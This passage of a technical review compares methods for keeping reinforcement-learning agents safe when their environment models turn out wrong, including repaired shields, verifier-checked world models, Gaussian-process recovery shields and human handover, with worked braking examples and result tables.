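if no controller can meet the guarantees under the new assumptions:
    find out how the environment could defeat every controller
    weaken the guarantees until a controller can meet them
compute a new shield
```

The repaired rule for the mine is to pump when the water is high and there is no methane. A separate requirement, that high water eventually clears, needs a new assumption that the methane repeatedly disappears for two steps in a row. Otherwise the pump might never be able to run.

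Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification fits the observed history, that some controller can satisfy it, and that the agent can continue from its current state. The agent is therefore never left without a permitted action. But the theorem does not limit how much the repair may weaken a guarantee.

For the car with weak brakes, the repair would replace "at least 2.5 m/s²" with "at least 1.5". No controller could then avoid the obstacle from 20.75 metres at 8.5 m/s, so the only possible repair would be to weaken the rule against hitting it. The new shield would have a valid proof, but the car would still crash. An engineer needs to specify which guarantees a repair must never change and what the machine should do if no repair can preserve them.

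For the mine, Georgescu and colleagues trained agents under the original assumption, then tested them in an environment that violated it. The results are averages over ten runs, except for the fixed controller, which doesn't learn:

| Controller | Reward in the test | Runs that met the repaired guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent, fixed shield with both original guarantees | −747 | 0% |
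| Learning agent, repaired shield | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |

Learning with the repair gets only slightly less reward than with the fixed shield, and still much more than a fixed controller. The 100% refers to the *repaired* guarantees, so the pump may not always have run when the water was high.

In the video game Seaquest, a submarine must rescue divers before its oxygen runs out. In the test version, oxygen runs out twice as fast below a certain depth. The repair kept the oxygen rule and dropped the requirement to reach some deeper areas, a compromise an engineer would want. The agent met the repaired guarantees in every test and earned an average reward of 58.8, against 75.6 for an agent whose shield had the right oxygen model from the start. With five runs each and standard errors of 20 and 14, that difference could be due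 to chance. An agent whose shield kept the wrong oxygen model earned no reward and never succeeded.

The method needs a finite list of true-or-false facts about the environment. Georgescu and colleagues also concede that repeated repairs can become slow, which is a problem for a moving car because it can't pause during these repairs as a pump or a game can.

### Writing a new model, or asking for help

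*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a more ambitious form of repair. When an agent meets something new, a language model writes a small program that describes the new environment. A verifier checks the program against a formal specification and returns counterexamples, which the language model uses to revise it. The agent then acts, gathers more observations and repeats the process. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot finds a corridor blocked and gets a new verified model, which it uses to route around the blockage.

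This is a research agenda without experiments. It addresses a gap in μ-learning, which can use only models built beforehand. However, the verifier can establish only that the program satisfies the specification, and many programs may fit the first few observations. The new model is a candidate like any other, so the robot still needs safe ways to wait and to test it.

A person may understand the situation better than any of these programs, but needs time to take over. Fisac and colleagues note that handing an aircraft back to a pilot is notorious for causing accidents. The car at 8.5 m/s would reach the obstacle in 2.4 seconds if it coasted. If it brakes fully from the start, it hits the obstacle at 3.2 m/s. If it coasts for two seconds while a driver works out what is wrong, and then brakes fully, it hits the obstacle at 7.8 m/s.

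The machine therefore needs a fallback that works until the person takes over. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent calls its mentor before a risky action, when the mentor may still have time to help.

### A model that observations rarely refute

A flexible statistical model seems to avoid an empty set of candidates. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses Gaussian processes to learn all of a machine's motion. A Gaussian distribution gives every possible reading some probability, so no reading strictly contradicts it, and an unexpected one becomes another data point.

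The shield relies on a backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the machine never leaves under that controller. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took the action once and the backup controller then ran for up to N steps. It represents the uncertainty at each step as an ellipsoid around the predicted state. The shield permits the action if every ellipsoid lies within the safe region and the last one also lies within the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts immediately.

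If the machine starts in the invariant set and each check has a failure probability of at most ε_t, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most the sum of the ε_t. With a risk of 10⁻⁴ per step, the machine stays safe for 200 steps with a probability of at least 98%. (The paper gives the risk as 10⁻⁵, but its overall bounds match 10⁻⁴.) Estimating a risk this small by simulation would take about 46,000 trial recoveries for each action, so the program uses a formula based on Gaussian distributions instead.

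At the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in all ten tasks, averaged over five runs each. Staying safe sometimes greatly reduced its reward. When balancing a pole on a cart while moving at a target speed, it earned 30.7, compared with 152 for an agent trained to respect the safety limit only on average, which had a safety probability of 98%.

Instead of requiring an accurate candidate model, the guarantee depends on several other assumptions. One is calibration, meaning that the real motion stays within an error bound computed from the predicted uncertainty. This assumption failed early in training, when imperfect calibration led to safety violations. The method has no equivalent of a model monitor to report such a failure.

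Calibration can also fail later. Suppose a car has taken 1,000 braking measurements in nearly the same state, all close to 5 m/s², when the road freezes and the next reading is 1.5 m/s². The new estimate is roughly the average of all the readings, so it falls by less than 0.004 m/s². The predicted uncertainty doesn't grow. As Fisac and colleagues note, it depends on where the measurements were taken, not on their values, unless the program refits the process's settings. μ-learning would have dropped the B = 5 candidate after that reading. Fisac and colleagues suggest including time as an input, so that old measurements count for less.

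Another assumption is that the predicted states follow a Gaussian distribution. Goodall tested this with 5,000 simulated samples per step. The cart-pole task mostly passed, but one of the obstacle tasks failed at 13 of 21 steps, including the last nine. With so many samples, a test can detect harmless deviations, and Goodall adds that the approximate sampling may partly explain the failures. Still, 5,000 samples provide very little information about events with a probability of 10⁻⁴.

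The ellipsoids may also be too small. The program chooses their radius as if the state were a single number. For a state of four numbers, such as that of the cart and pole, an ellipsoid of that radius contains about 99.2% of a Gaussian distribution rather than 99.99%. The check limits the risk of crossing any one straight boundary at any one step to 10⁻⁴, but a recovery may involve several boundaries and many steps.

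Finally, Goodall assumes that the backup controller and its invariant set are given. Somebody has to derive them from a model of the machine, even though the method is meant for unknown physics. In the hardest task, making a simulated one-legged robot hop forward, the shield intervened at every step. The robot stayed upright and collected the full reward for doing so, but the learned policy never controlled it. Goodall concludes that the method's practical performance depends critically on the backup controller and the size of its invariant set.

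### Which responses keep a proof

Physics sets a limit that applies to every response. A car at speed v with a gap g can stop only if its brakes deliver more than v²/2g. At 10 m/s and 30 metres, the limit is 1.67 m/s², so brakes of 1.7 would have left a way out and brakes of 1.5 did not. Within that limit, the responses differ in the surprises they can handle with a proof:

| Response | Bound on the surprise | What the proof then covers |
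| --- | --- | --- |
| Permit everything, or use an unverified model | none is enough | nothing |
| Reserve model | the current state satisfies the reserve's invariant, and the reserve is accurate from then on | the original safety condition |
| Fallback with a prediction monitor | the deviation stays within a known size for one cycle, and the fallback then works as modelled | the original safety condition |
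| Shrinking region | predictions are right along one whole boundary at or below the current safety value | the original safety condition |
| Repaired specification | the environment satisfies the weakened assumptions | the weakened guarantees |
| Gaussian-process shield | errors stay calibrated and Gaussian, and the backup's invariant set is correct | the original safety condition, up to a stated probability |
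| Handing over to a person | a fallback keeps the machine safe until the person takes control | the waiting time only |

The car can check only some of these bounds when every candidate model has been falsified. It can test the reserve's invariant with one line of arithmetic, but not whether its brakes will still deliver 2.5 m/s² a second later, so an engineer has to justify the braking bound before the car drives.
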